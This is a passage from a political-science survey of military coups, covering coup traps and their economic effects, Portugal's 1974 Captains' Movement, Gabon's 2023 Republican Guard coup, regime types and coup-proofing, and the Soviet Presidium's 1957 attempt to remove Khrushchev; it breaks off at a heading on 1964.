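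Conditions that last for a decade or two could still explain much of the clustering. *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq 2026) describes one such condition, an "atmosphere of crisis" in which people widely expect that the president will not last. Lehoucq collected more than 320 coups in 18 countries between 1900 and 2014 and built a model that correctly predicted 80 percent of the successful ones. He found this atmosphere in histories, memoirs and newspapers from periods when the model wrongly predicted that a president would fall. The expectation is itself dangerous, because officers do not want to be the last defenders of a doomed government. Earlier coups help create it, as do unpopularity and failed policies, but a president can sometimes outlast it.

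On balance, a coup probably does raise the risk of another for some years, but by less than the simple comparison between countries suggests.

### Whether coups make countries poorer

If coups also reduced income, poverty and coups could reinforce each other indefinitely. Londregan and Poole found little evidence that they did. Two years later, Alesina and colleagues applied the same method to 113 countries over the same period, 1950 to 1982, and found that growth was significantly lower where governments were likely to collapse. They attribute the difference partly to a fuller list of controls for growth and partly to a broader definition of instability, which included lawful changes of government. They also found no sign that low growth made a government more likely to fall in the same year.

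Later research mostly supports Alesina and colleagues. Aya and Tucker studied 308 coup attempts between 1970 and 2023. In the raw data, growth averaged just over 1 percent in the year of a coup, against 2.7 percent the year before and 3.5 percent the year after. Because countries that have coups differ from others in many ways, Aya and Tucker weighted the coup-free country-years to match the ones with coups on the characteristics they could measure. On this comparison, a coup lowered growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the following five years. Private consumption and investment fell most, and the damage was greater when foreign governments imposed sanctions.

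In *Political Stability and Economic Prosperity* (2020), Blum and Gründler estimate a similar loss of 2 to 3 points a year from periods of instability in 180 countries. In *Uncertain Times*, Grier, Grier and Moncrieff look only at successful coups and find that income per person was 10 to 12 percent lower five years later than it would otherwise have been. They attribute most of this loss to falling investment, a weaker rule of law and more repression.

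None of these studies can fully rule out that a country was already heading for both a coup and a slump. The economist Erik Meyersson warns that weak institutions, social conflict and a politically powerful army can each raise the risk of a coup and hold back development. One way he addresses this is to compare successful coups with failed ones, since the countries in both groups were at risk. According to Gassebner and colleagues' summary of his results, the harm to growth came from successful coups against democracies. This could help explain why Londregan and Poole found so little effect on growth, if many of the coups in their data replaced one dictator with another.

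Even by the larger estimates, the effect is too small to keep a country in the trap. If each doubling of income cuts the risk of a coup by 40 to 70 percent, then losing 5 percent of income raises it by only 4 to 9 percent, and losing 10 to 12 percent raises it by roughly 8 to 25 percent. Bolivia's coup rate was 16 times the average, so its coups must have had causes other than the poverty that earlier coups created.

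### How countries get out

Elections are the best-supported way out of repeated coups in Latin America. Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán found that a recent coup raised the risk of another, but open political competition ended the cycle. Where competition was closed, a president's risk of being overthrown started high and fell as time passed without a coup, while under open competition the risk was lower on average from the start and stayed roughly level. A likely reason is that opponents who expect to win an election one day have less need of the army.

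Argentina had seven successful coups and 13 failed ones before they stopped. The military government that had seized power in 1976 gave way to an elected one in 1983, after defeat in the Falklands War, and civilians have governed since. In 2001 the economy collapsed and the president resigned amid riots. Officers had often intervened in such crises, but this time they did not, and Congress chose the president's successor.

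It is hard to say how much of this was due to political competition alone, because politicians can compete openly only if the army lets them. The result may also not hold in other countries, since democracy had no robust effect in the worldwide extreme bounds analysis. New democracies are more at risk of coups than established ones, as Chin and Wright stress in Bolivia's case.

Lehoucq names six countries that escaped the coup trap, and Argentina is not among them. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian coalitions survived attacks on their authority and negotiated a return to elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, dictators purged their rivals from the security forces and bought off or exiled their civilian opponents, and their regimes lasted for decades. Purges are a risky model to copy, because worldwide they are associated with more coup attempts, and Mexico and Nicaragua are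 known as successes because their rulers survived the purge.

In much of Africa, the ethnic composition of the army has contributed to coups. Early cross-national studies found no consistent link between ethnicity and coups, but *The ethnic army and the state* (Harkness 2016) argues that they overlooked how rulers recruit soldiers. Many new states inherited an officer corps drawn from several ethnic groups. When a president began to fill it with members of his own group, the other officers faced the end of their careers and had a reason to attempt a coup while they still commanded troops. *Statistical Tests* (Harkness 2018), a book chapter based on archival research in Africa, Europe and the United States, finds that countries that built ethnic armies this way had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others.

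Harkness finds that dismantling ethnic armies during later democratization also destabilized governments. The officers who had benefited from the old rules had the most to lose, so in these countries an election could provoke a coup, even though open competition is supposed to prevent coups.

### Conditions for a coup trap

One coup leads to another only if people who command armed force learn from it that they can remove a ruler, or at least that they can survive a failed attempt. Enough of them must keep their posts afterwards, or pass them to successors with the same access to troops. They also need a reason to try again, which is strongest when they have no lawful way to regain what they lost. Poverty raises the risk further where holding office pays far better than any other career.

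If the risk comes from a lasting feature of the country, such as an army recruited from one ethnic group, coup attempts will recur for as long as that feature remains, even if nobody learns anything from earlier coups. Officers who benefit from the feature may launch another coup to stop a government from changing it.

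## Portugal 1974: officers' professional grievances

Officers may turn on a government that threatens their careers even if their country has had no recent coup. Army captains overthrew Portugal's dictatorship on 25 April 1974, and the country's previous successful coup was in 1926. Nine months before the 1974 coup, many of these captains were protesting against a rule on promotions. Political scientists call this a corporate grievance, meaning a complaint by soldiers about institutional matters such as pay, promotion, equipment or the military's autonomy.

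### From a promotion decree to a coup

Since 1961 Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. Marcelo Caetano, who succeeded the dictator António de Oliveira Salazar in 1968, relaxed some controls at home but, as the historian Skorzynski notes, did not change colonial policy. By late 1973 the war in Mozambique had become a serious military problem. According to *O Movimento dos Capitães em Moçambique*, the independence movement Frelimo had established itself on three fronts and was infiltrating the province of Zambézia.

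The army was short of officers because too few young men applied to the Military Academy. To fill the gap, the government issued a decree on 13 July 1973 that let conscript officers who had served a tour in the war join the permanent officer corps after an intensive two-semester course. Some of them would then overtake career officers in seniority.

*A primeira reunião do Movimento dos Capitães* (Carvalho, Lourenço and Rezola, 2024) describes how the protest began. On 20 August the government amended the decree to calm senior officers. The next day, 51 career officers met secretly in Bissau, and a week later they wrote to the president and prime minister, saying that the short course had wounded their prestige and dignity. On 9 September, 136 captains and lieutenants met on a farm near Alcáçovas in southern Portugal and founded the Captains' Movement. Their petition drew about 300 signatures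 in Portugal, 97 in Angola and 105 in Mozambique.

Most of the 136 officers had come because of the decree. Others hoped to use the discontent to end the war, and feared that the government would blame the army for losing it, as it had blamed the army when India took Goa in 1961. One captain came even though he stood to benefit from the decree.

*A reunião de Óbidos, 1 de dezembro de 1973* (Daniel, Lourenço and Rezola, 2024) reports that on 6 October the movement's delegates agreed to resign from the army together unless the government revoked the decree, and that the organizers collected more than 700 requests to resign. The government suspended the decree six days later. In November it dismissed the defence and army ministers. It also promoted more than 200 officers and, shortly before the end of the year, promised the largest pay rise in the army's history, close to 100 percent for captains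 and colonels.

The movement kept growing. On 1 November it still described itself as free of any political character. On 24 November, Lieutenant Colonel Luís Ataíde Banazol openly proposed a coup to a meeting of 45 officers. A week later, at least 170 delegates met in the town of Óbidos to choose between three options:

- seize power and hand it to a military junta that would democratize the country;
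- let the government seek legitimacy through free elections, after a referendum on colonial policy;
- use purely military demands to restore the army's prestige and put pressure on the government.

The third option won, but the delegates also elected a committee of 19, decided to recruit in the navy and air force, and chose two generals, Francisco da Costa Gomes and António de Spínola, as prospective leaders. On 5 December, officers at a smaller meeting again rejected a coup, this time because the case for it was not yet strong enough. They decided to make professional demands that the government could not meet, hoping to force it to resign or, failing that, to prepare a coup.

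In February 1974, 26 officers met in a colonel's basement in Lisbon to discuss a political programme (Filamentos, *Carnations of Freedom*, 2024). The movement approved the programme, which promised to abolish the dictatorship and hold free elections, at a meeting in Cascais on 5 March. *A reunião de Cascais, 5 de março de 1974* (Carreiras, Lourenço and Rezola, 2024) calls that meeting the last decisive step towards the coup. The captains took power seven weeks later.

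### Why the concessions failed

Daniel and colleagues argue that the government offered the officers more money because it still believed their protest was purely professional, when their concern had already shifted to the war. The two issues were connected, because the government had issued the decree to supply the war with more officers than the Academy could produce. Suspending the decree left that shortage unsolved. Officers who worried about the army's prestige also increasingly blamed colonial policy, and promotions or pay rises could not change that.

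The protest had also made a coup more feasible. In the earlier formula, the decree lowered *S*, the value of the status quo, and the concessions raised it again. But by then the captains had a committee, contacts in more than 40 units and a good idea of who would join them. These raised *p*, their estimated chance of success, and the government could not lower it again by withdrawing the decree.

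Vasco Lourenço, one of the booklets' authors, was a leader of the movement and has an obvious reason to emphasize its political aims. He says that very few officers left after the government gave way on the decree. The movement's records from late 1973 suggest more hesitation, since its coordinating committee split over tactics and dissolved itself in mid-November, and the delegates at Óbidos voted against a coup. The concessions may have failed partly because they came after the officers had organized. Conceding earlier, before the Alcáçovas meeting, might have worked better, although it would not have ended the war.

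### Which complaints count as corporate

Samuel Finer's *The Man on Horseback* (1962) treats the military's corporate interests as one of several motives for intervention, alongside the national interest, the interests of a class or region, and personal ambition. Eric Nordlinger gives corporate interests more weight in *Soldiers in Politics* (1977). He argues that officers are most likely to intervene when civilians cut the military's budget, interfere in internal matters such as promotion, or build up a militia that could replace the military.

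In *The Grievances of Military Coup-Makers* (1973), William Thompson distinguishes complaints about the military's position, such as its autonomy and honour, from complaints about resources, such as pay and equipment. The Portuguese decree devalued the training of every Academy graduate, so it created a corporate grievance rather than a personal one, such as a captain's dislike of his posting. Personal and corporate grievances are harder to separate when a ruler dismisses commanders. Mauritania's 2008 coup followed the dismissal of the heads of every branch of the armed forces, which threatened both the commanders' careers and the military's control over its appointments.

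Changes to promotion rules tend to hurt middle-ranking officers more than generals. A captain has most of his career ahead of him, and each officer who overtakes him may delay his next promotion. A general has already reached the top, often owes his post to the ruler, and can complain to a minister in person. Captains also command soldiers directly. These differences are consistent with Albrecht and colleagues' finding that officers outside the political leadership led most coups. But armies have far more captains than generals, so the finding alone does not show that captains are more rebellious.

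Thompson tested part of the theory in a later article, *Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets*. If soldiers rebel because civilians neglect the military, corporate motives should be more common in coups against civilian governments than in coups against military ones. Among 229 coups between 1946 and 1970, he found no statistically significant difference worldwide, and only the coups in Asia gave the idea much support. Corporate grievances could still matter, but military rule does not seem to remove them, perhaps because a military government also has to decide whom to promote and which units to equip.

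### Pay and military budgets

Jonathan Powell's *Coups and Conflict* (2012) tested whether better-funded armies attempt fewer coups, using yearly data on 151 countries from 1962 to 2008. The model estimates the probability of an attempt and then the probability that it succeeds, because money could make soldiers more content but also more capable. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of military spending per soldier lowered the estimated risk of an attempt from 3.3 to 1.9 percent a year. Moving between the same percentiles of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers lowered the estimated risk by 31 percent.

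Powell's article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000, concludes that military characteristics matter far more than economic ones. The two are hard to separate, however, because rich countries generally spend more on each soldier. Some of the apparent effect of this spending may therefore come from wealth, even though Powell controls for income.

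Coups also affect budgets, because officers who seize power can give the military more money. Economists who compared successful coups with failed ones found that military spending rose by roughly one percent of GDP more after the successful ones, and that the whole difference came from coups against non-democracies. Even after they accounted for this effect and for each country's permanent traits, coups were more likely when military spending was a relatively small share of GDP. This is better evidence that low budgets contribute to coups than a simple correlation.

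Collier and Hoeffler (2006), in *Grand Extortion*, ask whether some budgets are in effect protection money. In their model, every officer has a small chance *r* of launching a coup, so a larger army is more dangerous to the government. The government chooses military spending *M* to maximize its own welfare, which can be written as

*U* = *bM* − (*c*/2)*M*² − *arM* − *dM*

The first two terms are the benefits of defence, which diminish as spending grows. The third is the cost of the coup risk, and the fourth is the value of other spending that the government gives up. The best level of spending is

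*M* = (*b* − *d* − *ar*) / *c*,

so a government whose officers are more dangerous should spend less on them.

Collier and Hoeffler then assume that officers can threaten to raise the risk of a coup unless they get a larger military budget. Because a threat may lead to a purge, officers gain from making threats only where the risk is already high enough to win them a large concession. Above that level of risk, the government increases the military budget as the risk rises.

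Their worldwide data on successful coups fit this pattern. Governments cut spending as the risk rose to about 9 percent a year, then increased spending as the risk rose further. The risk for a country with average characteristics was only 1.57 percent. In Africa, where the risk was much higher, governments responded by spending more, which reduced the risk of a successful coup but had a weaker effect on plots and attempts. Worldwide, spending had no significant effect on coup risk.

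African rulers could also have been paying for presidential guards and other forces to keep the army in check. Collier and Hoeffler consider this less likely because governments in the worldwide sample cut spending when the risk of a coup rose. But the worldwide pattern does not rule out this explanation for Africa, since the rulers who most fear a coup have the strongest reason to build rival forces.

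The African result is also fragile. In *Coup Traps*, Collier and Hoeffler (2005) used the same records of African coups and found that higher military spending, if anything, increased the risk of a plot. Spending per soldier had no significant effect, but they stress that it is a weak proxy for pay, because buying aircraft raises it without raising soldiers' pay.

### Pretexts, and armies that never rebel

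A stated grievance may not be the real motive. Before the decree appeared, a small group of Portuguese officers had planned to send the whole officer corps a critique of the country's condition. They were still wondering how to find everyone's address when the decree made the mailing unnecessary. From 5 December 1973, the movement's leaders used professional demands to pressure the government.

The decree still mattered because it brought in officers the political group could not have reached otherwise. Daniel and colleagues describe the officer corps as depoliticized and little inclined to insubordination. Officers could meet to discuss promotions without thinking of themselves as conspirators, and many came to support a coup only after months of such meetings. A grievance can therefore help cause a coup even if it is not the leaders' main motive.

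Most armies with grievances never attempt a coup, which is a harder problem for the theory. Thompson's 229 cases are all coups, so they cannot show how common the same complaints were in armies that did not attempt one. Powell points out that the international press rarely reports pay cuts or forced resignations unless a coup follows, so researchers have no reliable data on grievances that did not lead to coups.

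Records of this kind do exist for the Royal Navy, and sociologists have used them to compare voyages with and without mutinies between 1740 and 1820. Mutiny was most likely when sailors had unexpected grievances on top of the ordinary hardships of their position. The Portuguese captains similarly faced a long war and then an unexpected change to their promotions. But a mutiny needs only one crew and does not target the head of government, so the comparison is only suggestive.

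Powell's results also conflict with the extreme bounds analysis, in which no military characteristic passed. One possible reason is that total budgets measure grievances badly. The Portuguese decree affected relative seniority, which does not appear in any budget, and the pay rise would have made the army look more contented just before it overthrew the government. Budgets may also miss differences between ranks. Data that separate coup attempts by rank suggest that military spending restrains senior officers, while attempts by junior officers depend more on social spending.

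Poor measurement can hide a real effect, but it is not evidence that the effect exists. The case for corporate grievances rests mainly on histories of individual coups, which usually allow other explanations. *The deep roots of the Carnation revolution* (Olivas Osuna, 2014) places the Portuguese coup in a tradition of military intervention going back 150 years. That tradition could help explain why the captains considered a coup at all, but the decree and the war better explain why they organized in 1973.

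### When a professional complaint can lead to a coup

Officers will see a rule change as a wrong done to all of them only if they share a professional identity. In Portugal, that identity came from the Academy, and it was strong enough that captains on different continents signed the same petition.

They must also be hard to replace. Caetano could not have kept the war going if even half of the 700 officers had carried out their threat to resign. After the Óbidos meeting, the army's commanders did not dare punish the officers who had attended. Instead, they punished the conscript corporal who had found the venue by transferring him to the Azores.

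People in many professions can threaten to resign over a grievance, but only a group that controls enough force to remove the government can stage a coup over one. The captains commanded troops and could give them orders without going through the generals.

Finally, officers have more reason to use force if they have no effective way to complain. The captains got the decree suspended, but under a dictatorship they had no lawful way to change the policy behind it. Free elections and a referendum on the colonies might have given them a way, and some delegates at Óbidos had wanted to offer the government a chance to hold both.

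## Gabon 2023: regime type and rule by one person or family

On 30 August 2023, Gabon's Republican Guard, which protected President Ali Bongo, removed him and made its own commander president. The Guard was the unit closest to the ruler, whereas Portugal's captains commanded troops but had no place in the dictator's circle. Gabon is an oil-exporting country of about two million people in Central Africa, and Bongo's family had ruled it for 56 years. His father, Omar, was president for 41 of them, and Ali took over after Omar died in 2009.

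### How the guard took power

Gabon voted on 26 August without international observers. As the polls closed, the government shut down the internet and imposed a curfew, according to International IDEA's *Gabon* (2023). Early on 30 August the election commission declared that Bongo had won a third term with 64.27 percent of the vote, against 30.7 percent for his main opponent, Albert Ondo Ossa. Opposition parties called the result fraudulent.

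DW's *Gabon* (2023) reports that gunfire broke out in central Libreville, the capital, shortly after the announcement. About a dozen guardsmen and police officers then appeared on state television, apparently from the presidential compound. They cancelled the election and dissolved parliament (statement quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Gabon coup attempt after the re-election of President Ali Bongo* (2023)). Africanews' *Gabon coup* (2023) places the broadcast "moments after" the result, while other reports put it hours later. The soldiers held Bongo under house arrest and named the guard's commander, General Brice Clotaire Oligui Nguema, as transitional president.

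Many people in Libreville celebrated the coup. Gabon exported six billion dollars' worth of oil in 2022, yet nearly 40 percent of people aged 15 to 24 were out of work in 2020. In PBS's *Gabon election a 'smokescreen' for soldiers planning ouster of unpopular president* (2023), Joseph Siegle of the Africa Center for Strategic Studies told the Associated Press that these grievances had little to do with the coup. He inferred from its timing and speed that the officers had planned it in advance. Even if he is right about their motives, the election probably helped them, because few people will risk their lives to defend a president if they don't believe he won.

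Oligui Nguema has since been elected president, in April 2025. Gabonews' *Oligui Nguema : quinze mois après son élection* (2026) dates his presidency from that election, and in October 2026 Gabonews listed him as both head of state and head of government. Gabon has a new constitution and new electoral laws, and 30 August is now a public holiday. PressAfrik's *Gabon* (2026) reports that on the eve of the coup's third anniversary he paid tribute to the soldiers who had helped him take power.

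L'Union's *Gouvernance : Oligui Nguema défend son action et ses ambitions* (2026) summarizes an interview from that June in which he promised that there would be no Oligui dynasty and asked voters to judge him at the end of his seven-year term. Prosecutors are pursuing Bongo's wife and son. Oligui Nguema denied her accusations of torture and blamed Bongo's entourage, not Bongo himself, for the old government's decisions. Gabon no longer has a ruling family, but Oligui Nguema holds both of its top executive offices.

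### Most coups hit autocracies, yet democracy fails the test

The LSE students found that more than 90 percent of coups occurred under non-democratic governments. Yet democracy was not a robust predictor of coups in the extreme bounds analysis by Gassebner and colleagues. This was clearest when they compared each country only with itself. The share of democracy's estimated effects on one side of zero was then 0.53, close to the minimum of 0.5.

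Careless coding is an unlikely explanation. Gassebner and colleagues counted a country as a democracy if contested elections filled its main offices and incumbents left when they lost. For years with a coup, they identified the regime in place in the month of the coup. In Fiji, for example, an election in April 1987 brought in a new government, and coups followed in May and October. Using yearly data would link both coups to whatever regime Fiji had at the end of 1986.

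A better explanation is that autocracies and democracies differ in other ways. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world has 50 autocracies and 50 democracies. A recent coup gives 45 of the autocracies and 5 of the democracies a 10 percent annual risk of another attempt, and the other countries have no risk. Autocracies would then suffer 90 percent of the attempts, even though a democracy with a recent coup faces the same risk as an autocracy with one. An analysis that holds coup history constant would correctly find no effect of democracy.

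If open elections end a run of coups, as they seem to have done in Latin America, controlling for coup history also hides that benefit.

In *Coup d'État and Democracy* (2016), Curtis Bell, who developed CoupCast, instead compares democracies with civilian autocracies, leaving out military governments, which are the most coup-prone. Democracies faced about as many attempts as civilian autocracies, but attempts against democracies were nearly twice as likely to succeed. Bell argues that limits on executive power, such as a president's inability to jail rivals at will, give rivals less reason to strike first but also leave the president with fewer ways to stop them if they do. In his data, democracies were about half as likely to use coup-related repression.

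In the earlier formula, the limits raise both *S*, the value of the status quo, and *p*, the chance of success. These changes have opposite effects on the number of attempts, so it may hardly change.

Selection could also produce part of this pattern. The colonel in the earlier example needed a 70 percent chance of success when his career was safe, but only 40 percent when he expected arrest. If officers in democracies more often have safe careers, they will attempt only the more promising coups, and a larger share will succeed even if democratic governments are no easier to overthrow.

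### Regimes between democracy and autocracy

Gabon is hard to classify as either a democracy or an autocracy. The 2023 presidential election was the sixth since the one-party state formally ended in 1990, and all six were contentious (Ofoulhast-Othamot, *Gabon coup*, 2023). Political scientists use the terms "hybrid regime" and "anocracy" for regimes like this, in which the ruler holds elections but does not allow the opposition a fair chance of winning.

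The LSE students argue that hybrid regimes are the most exposed to coups. A full democracy has legitimacy and a lawful way to remove its leaders, while a full autocracy has the surveillance and patronage to keep plotters apart. A hybrid regime lacks both protections. They also found that rising poverty and military spending were associated with a larger increase in coup risk in hybrid regimes than elsewhere.

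This is suggestive, but their published summary gives no coup rate for hybrid regimes to compare with the rates for other regimes. They also used the Cline Center's list, which includes self-coups, so some of the events in hybrid regimes may be power grabs by elected presidents rather than attacks on them. A study by Arbatli and Arbatli covering 1960 to 2000 offers independent support. According to Gassebner and colleagues, it links anocracy to more coups in at least some of its tests and finds no significant effect for full autocracy. Gassebner and colleagues' own analysis could not test this because it divided countries only into democracies and non-democracies.

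Gabon had been a hybrid regime for 33 years when its Republican Guard seized power in 2023. The category may help identify countries at risk, but it is little help in predicting when a coup will happen.

### Party, military and personalist regimes

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz classify autocracies by who chooses the leader and makes policy. In a military regime, a group of officers does this, as in Argentina from 1976 to 1983. In a dominant-party regime, an organized party does, as in Mexico until 2000. In a personalist regime, such as Idi Amin's Uganda, one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces. The table matches Powell and Thyne's 491 coup attempts to these types, and the rates are approximate.

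| Regime type | Share of country-years | Share of coup attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 5.6% | 22% | 16 |
| Personalist | 13% | 23% | 7 |
| Dominant-party | 22.6% | 16.7% | 3 |

The remaining attempts hit democracies, monarchies and governments that the scheme does not classify.

Soldiers attempt coups most often against military regimes, perhaps because a junta consists of several people who each command troops, and officers outside it have seen how its members took power. But military regimes also tend to arise in countries that already have frequent coups, so the table exaggerates the effect of regime type itself. When Bove and Rivera accounted for past coups and other conditions, none of the three types had a significant effect, according to the summary by Gassebner and colleagues, but having an elected legislature was consistently associated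 with fewer coups.

Legislatures and parties seem to deter reshuffling coups, which replace the leader and leave the regime in place, but not regime-change coups, which remove the whole ruling group (Kim and Sudduth, *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, 2021). That makes sense if these institutions give insiders a share of power, since they offer little to the people they exclude. The two kinds of coup are about equally common. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists 40 successful reshuffling coups and 38 successful regime-change coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006.

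### What personalist rule does to the threat

Rulers can hold more or less personal power under any of these regime types. Chin and Wright, with Abel Escribà-Folch and Wonjun Song, studied how this affected the ways elites tried to remove rulers in autocracies between 1946 and 2010. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* summarizes their results. Where the ruler's personal control was low, elites mostly used reshuffling coups. At moderate levels, they turned to regime-change coups. At high levels, even these became too risky, and assassination became more likely.

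A probable reason is that insiders can replace a leader only if they can organize without the leader's consent. A party committee or a junta lets them do so. When the ruler personally appoints and dismisses everyone, each insider depends on the ruler alone, and an assassination requires fewer accomplices than a coup. The study concerns threats from elites, so it does not show whether personalist rule also makes popular uprisings more likely.

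Causation may partly run the other way. A failed coup gives the surviving ruler a pretext to remove rivals and take more control, so some rulers are highly personalist because they have already defeated their insiders. Personalist regimes still face seven coup attempts per hundred country-years, well above the worldwide average of four.

Gabon only partly fits the pattern. The plotters were insiders, as in a reshuffling coup, and were the people the regime had trusted most, but the new government prosecuted the old ruler's family. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* codes a failed coup attempt as aimed at regime change if the plotters would have ruled without a family that had passed power from father to son. By that test, Gabon's coup was a regime-change coup.

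### Rival units and relatives

Coup-proofing means taking steps to make a coup harder. One common method is counterbalancing, in which a ruler builds presidential guards, militarized police or militias outside the army's command so that no single force can take power unopposed.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested counterbalancing, the use of rival security forces to check the army, with new cross-national data on security forces and 16 case studies. Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gave some soldiers a reason to resist. It did not make attempts rarer, and in the year after a ruler created a new force, the odds of an attempt rose. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), on her later book, De Bruin explains that rival units breed resentment in the army and make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

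Haiti under François Duvalier illustrates both effects. Duvalier built up a presidential guard and a private militia, the Tontons Macoutes, and broke up the regular forces until they could hardly fight. In April 1970 the crews of three cutters from the coast guard, which he had neglected, shelled the National Palace in a failed revolt. According to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, nobody on land joined them, and they sailed to the American base at Guantánamo.

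Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In data from 1975 to 1999, dividing the military reduced the risk of coup attempts up to about two equally strong organizations, but dividing it further raised the risk again. They find no such pattern in whether attempts succeeded.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. Studies of this kind often use the effective number of military organizations,

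*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …),

where each *s* is one organization's share of the country's troops. Two equal forces give *N* = 2. An army with 90 percent of the troops and a guard with 10 percent give 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, hardly different from an undivided army. But the guard may be the only force inside the palace gates, and its position matters more than its size. De Bruin's data record forces outside the army's command, which is closer to what a ruler cares about. A U-shaped effect would also explain why this number failed the extreme bounds analysis, which tested only linear effects. A literature review in *Coup-proofing* likewise concludes that the results depend on the type of force, the data and the stage of the coup.

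Rulers also put relatives and members of their own group in military commands, since these people can expect to lose their positions if the ruler is overthrown. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi's tribe, the Qaddafa, was the senior partner in the regime, while the Warfalla tribe, though loyal, held no key posts in the air force or internal security. But relatives can also be rivals because they have a claim to succeed the ruler, as in Oman, where the sultan's son deposed him in 1970.

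Both methods shift the danger of a coup to whoever commands the trusted unit. A guard strong enough to stop the army can also arrest the president, and in Gabon no other force came to Bongo's defence.

### Cameroon: a long personal rule that survived

Long personal rule does not always end in a coup. Paul Biya had governed Cameroon, Gabon's northern neighbour, for 40 years when Bongo fell, and no coup against him had succeeded. Members of his palace guard rebelled in April 1984, but loyal army units defeated them, so an army can also counterbalance a ruler's guard.

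Biya acted as if he felt threatened. PBS reports that he reshuffled his military commanders within hours of the announcement of Gabon's new leader. Frequent reshuffles make it harder for a commander to build a personal following, which may have helped Biya stay in power. The evidence for this is thin, however, because rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to reshuffle, which makes the effect hard to measure.

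Biya's survival also does not prove that his methods worked. On 29 August 2023, the day before the coup, Gabon would have looked like a similar success because the Bongos had ruled for longer and soldiers who tried to overthrow them in 2019 had quickly failed. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* similarly finds that in the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, coups became rarer and rulers lasted longer, but their underlying risk of falling to a coup remained high.

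### When a guard can replace the ruler it protects

A guard commander can take power only if the guard's soldiers will follow the commander against the ruler. They are more likely to do so if they get their pay and appointments through the commander, and less likely if commanders change often. The guard must also control access to the ruler, so that it can act before anyone else knows.

The plotters need other armed forces to be too weak, distant or indifferent to resist in the first hours. This condition is already met if the ruler has weakened the army to protect the guard. A disputed election or a widely unpopular ruler also helps the plotters, because officers elsewhere then have little reason to fight.

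The commander also needs to gain more from ruling than from guarding the ruler. This is most likely where the presidency controls the state's revenue and appointments and no party or council can prevent a new ruler from keeping that control.

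## The Soviet Union 1957 and 1964: when a ruler's colleagues try to remove him

Unlike Gabon's president, the leader of the Soviet Union governed with a committee that could vote him out. Its members tried twice to remove Nikita Khrushchev, who had become first secretary, or head, of the Communist Party in 1953. They failed in June 1957 and succeeded in October 1964.

The committee was the Presidium, another name for the Politburo, which had 11 voting members in 1957. It formally answered to the Central Committee, a much larger body of party, government and military officials from across the country, but the Central Committee usually approved whatever the Presidium decided.

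### June 1957: a majority loses

After Stalin died in 1953, his successors agreed to rule collectively. Khrushchev then weakened them one at a time. He engineered Georgy Malenkov's removal as premier in 1955 and took the foreign ministry from Vyacheslav Molotov in 1956. On 19 May 1957 he criticized Molotov in front of a gathering of intellectuals, many of whom were not even party members.

Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, argues that Khrushchev's drive for dominance, more than any policy, united his opponents. Several had long been on bad terms, and some said they did not object to the party's policies. Brown (2025), in *‘She Saved Him’*, describes the opponents as trying to halt his reforms and his break with Stalin's legacy. Torigian's account better explains why such different people joined forces, but some also had a more personal motive. Molotov, Malenkov and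 Lazar Kaganovich had taken part in Stalin's mass killings, and in April 1957 Khrushchev had demanded that the older leaders explain how they had brought an innocent general to trial. In the earlier formula, the prospect of punishment lowered *S*, the value of leaving things as they were.

The plotters meant to remove Khrushchev on Tuesday 18 June. They called a Presidium meeting for that afternoon, on the pretext of discussing speeches for Leningrad's 250th anniversary. Two of Khrushchev's allies were absent, and the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had let the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, leave for a training exercise 65 kilometres away. Six of the eight voting members present opposed Khrushchev.

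Brown reconstructs what went wrong from the unedited testimony that participants gave days later. Shortly before the meeting, Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's only voting ally in the room, whispered to a junior colleague, Ekaterina Furtseva, that the others were plotting something. She replied that they had to get Zhukov. Accounts differ on who called him, but it was probably Furtseva or Leonid Brezhnev, another junior member. Zhukov drove back at 120 kilometres an hour. The meeting broke up undecided because Khrushchev and Bulganin had to attend a reception.

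When all the voting members met, they split seven to four against Khrushchev. His supporters stalled with long speeches while military planes and KGB cars brought Central Committee members to Moscow. On Friday about 20 of them, including Marshal Ivan Konev and Ivan Serov, the head of the KGB security police, forced their way into the meeting and demanded a full session of the Central Committee. The committee met from 22 to 29 June and condemned the plotters.

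Nobody kept official minutes of the Presidium's four days of argument, and Khrushchev's aides later edited the record of the Central Committee session in his favour. Mikoyan and Zhukov each claimed to have saved him, and Brown makes a good case that Furtseva was at least as important on the first day. The accounts agree that Khrushchev would have lost without the delay. Mikoyan told the Central Committee that two or three more hours could have changed the outcome.

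### Who had the last word

Khrushchev won by moving the decision from the Presidium to the Central Committee. The Central Committee outranked the Presidium on paper, but according to Torigian it had never overruled a Presidium majority, and Khrushchev was unsure that it could. Serov recalled telling him that he would not surrender the KGB without a Central Committee decision, and Zhukov said the same about the defence ministry. Khrushchev answered that the Presidium had the right to remove them. The heads of the KGB and the defence ministry therefore helped to settle which body had the final say.

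Zhukov also told the Presidium that the army would not support removals from the leadership. One of the plotters, Maksim Saburov, feared that tanks would follow the officers who had come to the door. At the Central Committee session, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of authorizing 38,679 executions, which let Khrushchev's side present the plot as an attempt to escape responsibility for them. Khrushchev had also taken part in the terror, but he controlled the agencies that held the files.

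The rules still limited what the winners could do. Zhukov offered to arrest the plotters, but a colleague asked what crime they had committed, and Khrushchev took the dispute to the Central Committee instead. The plotters accepted its verdict and did not call on anyone to resist. Torigian concludes that institutions mattered in the Soviet Union but were too weak to decide a struggle for power on their own.

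### October 1964: the plotters prepare first

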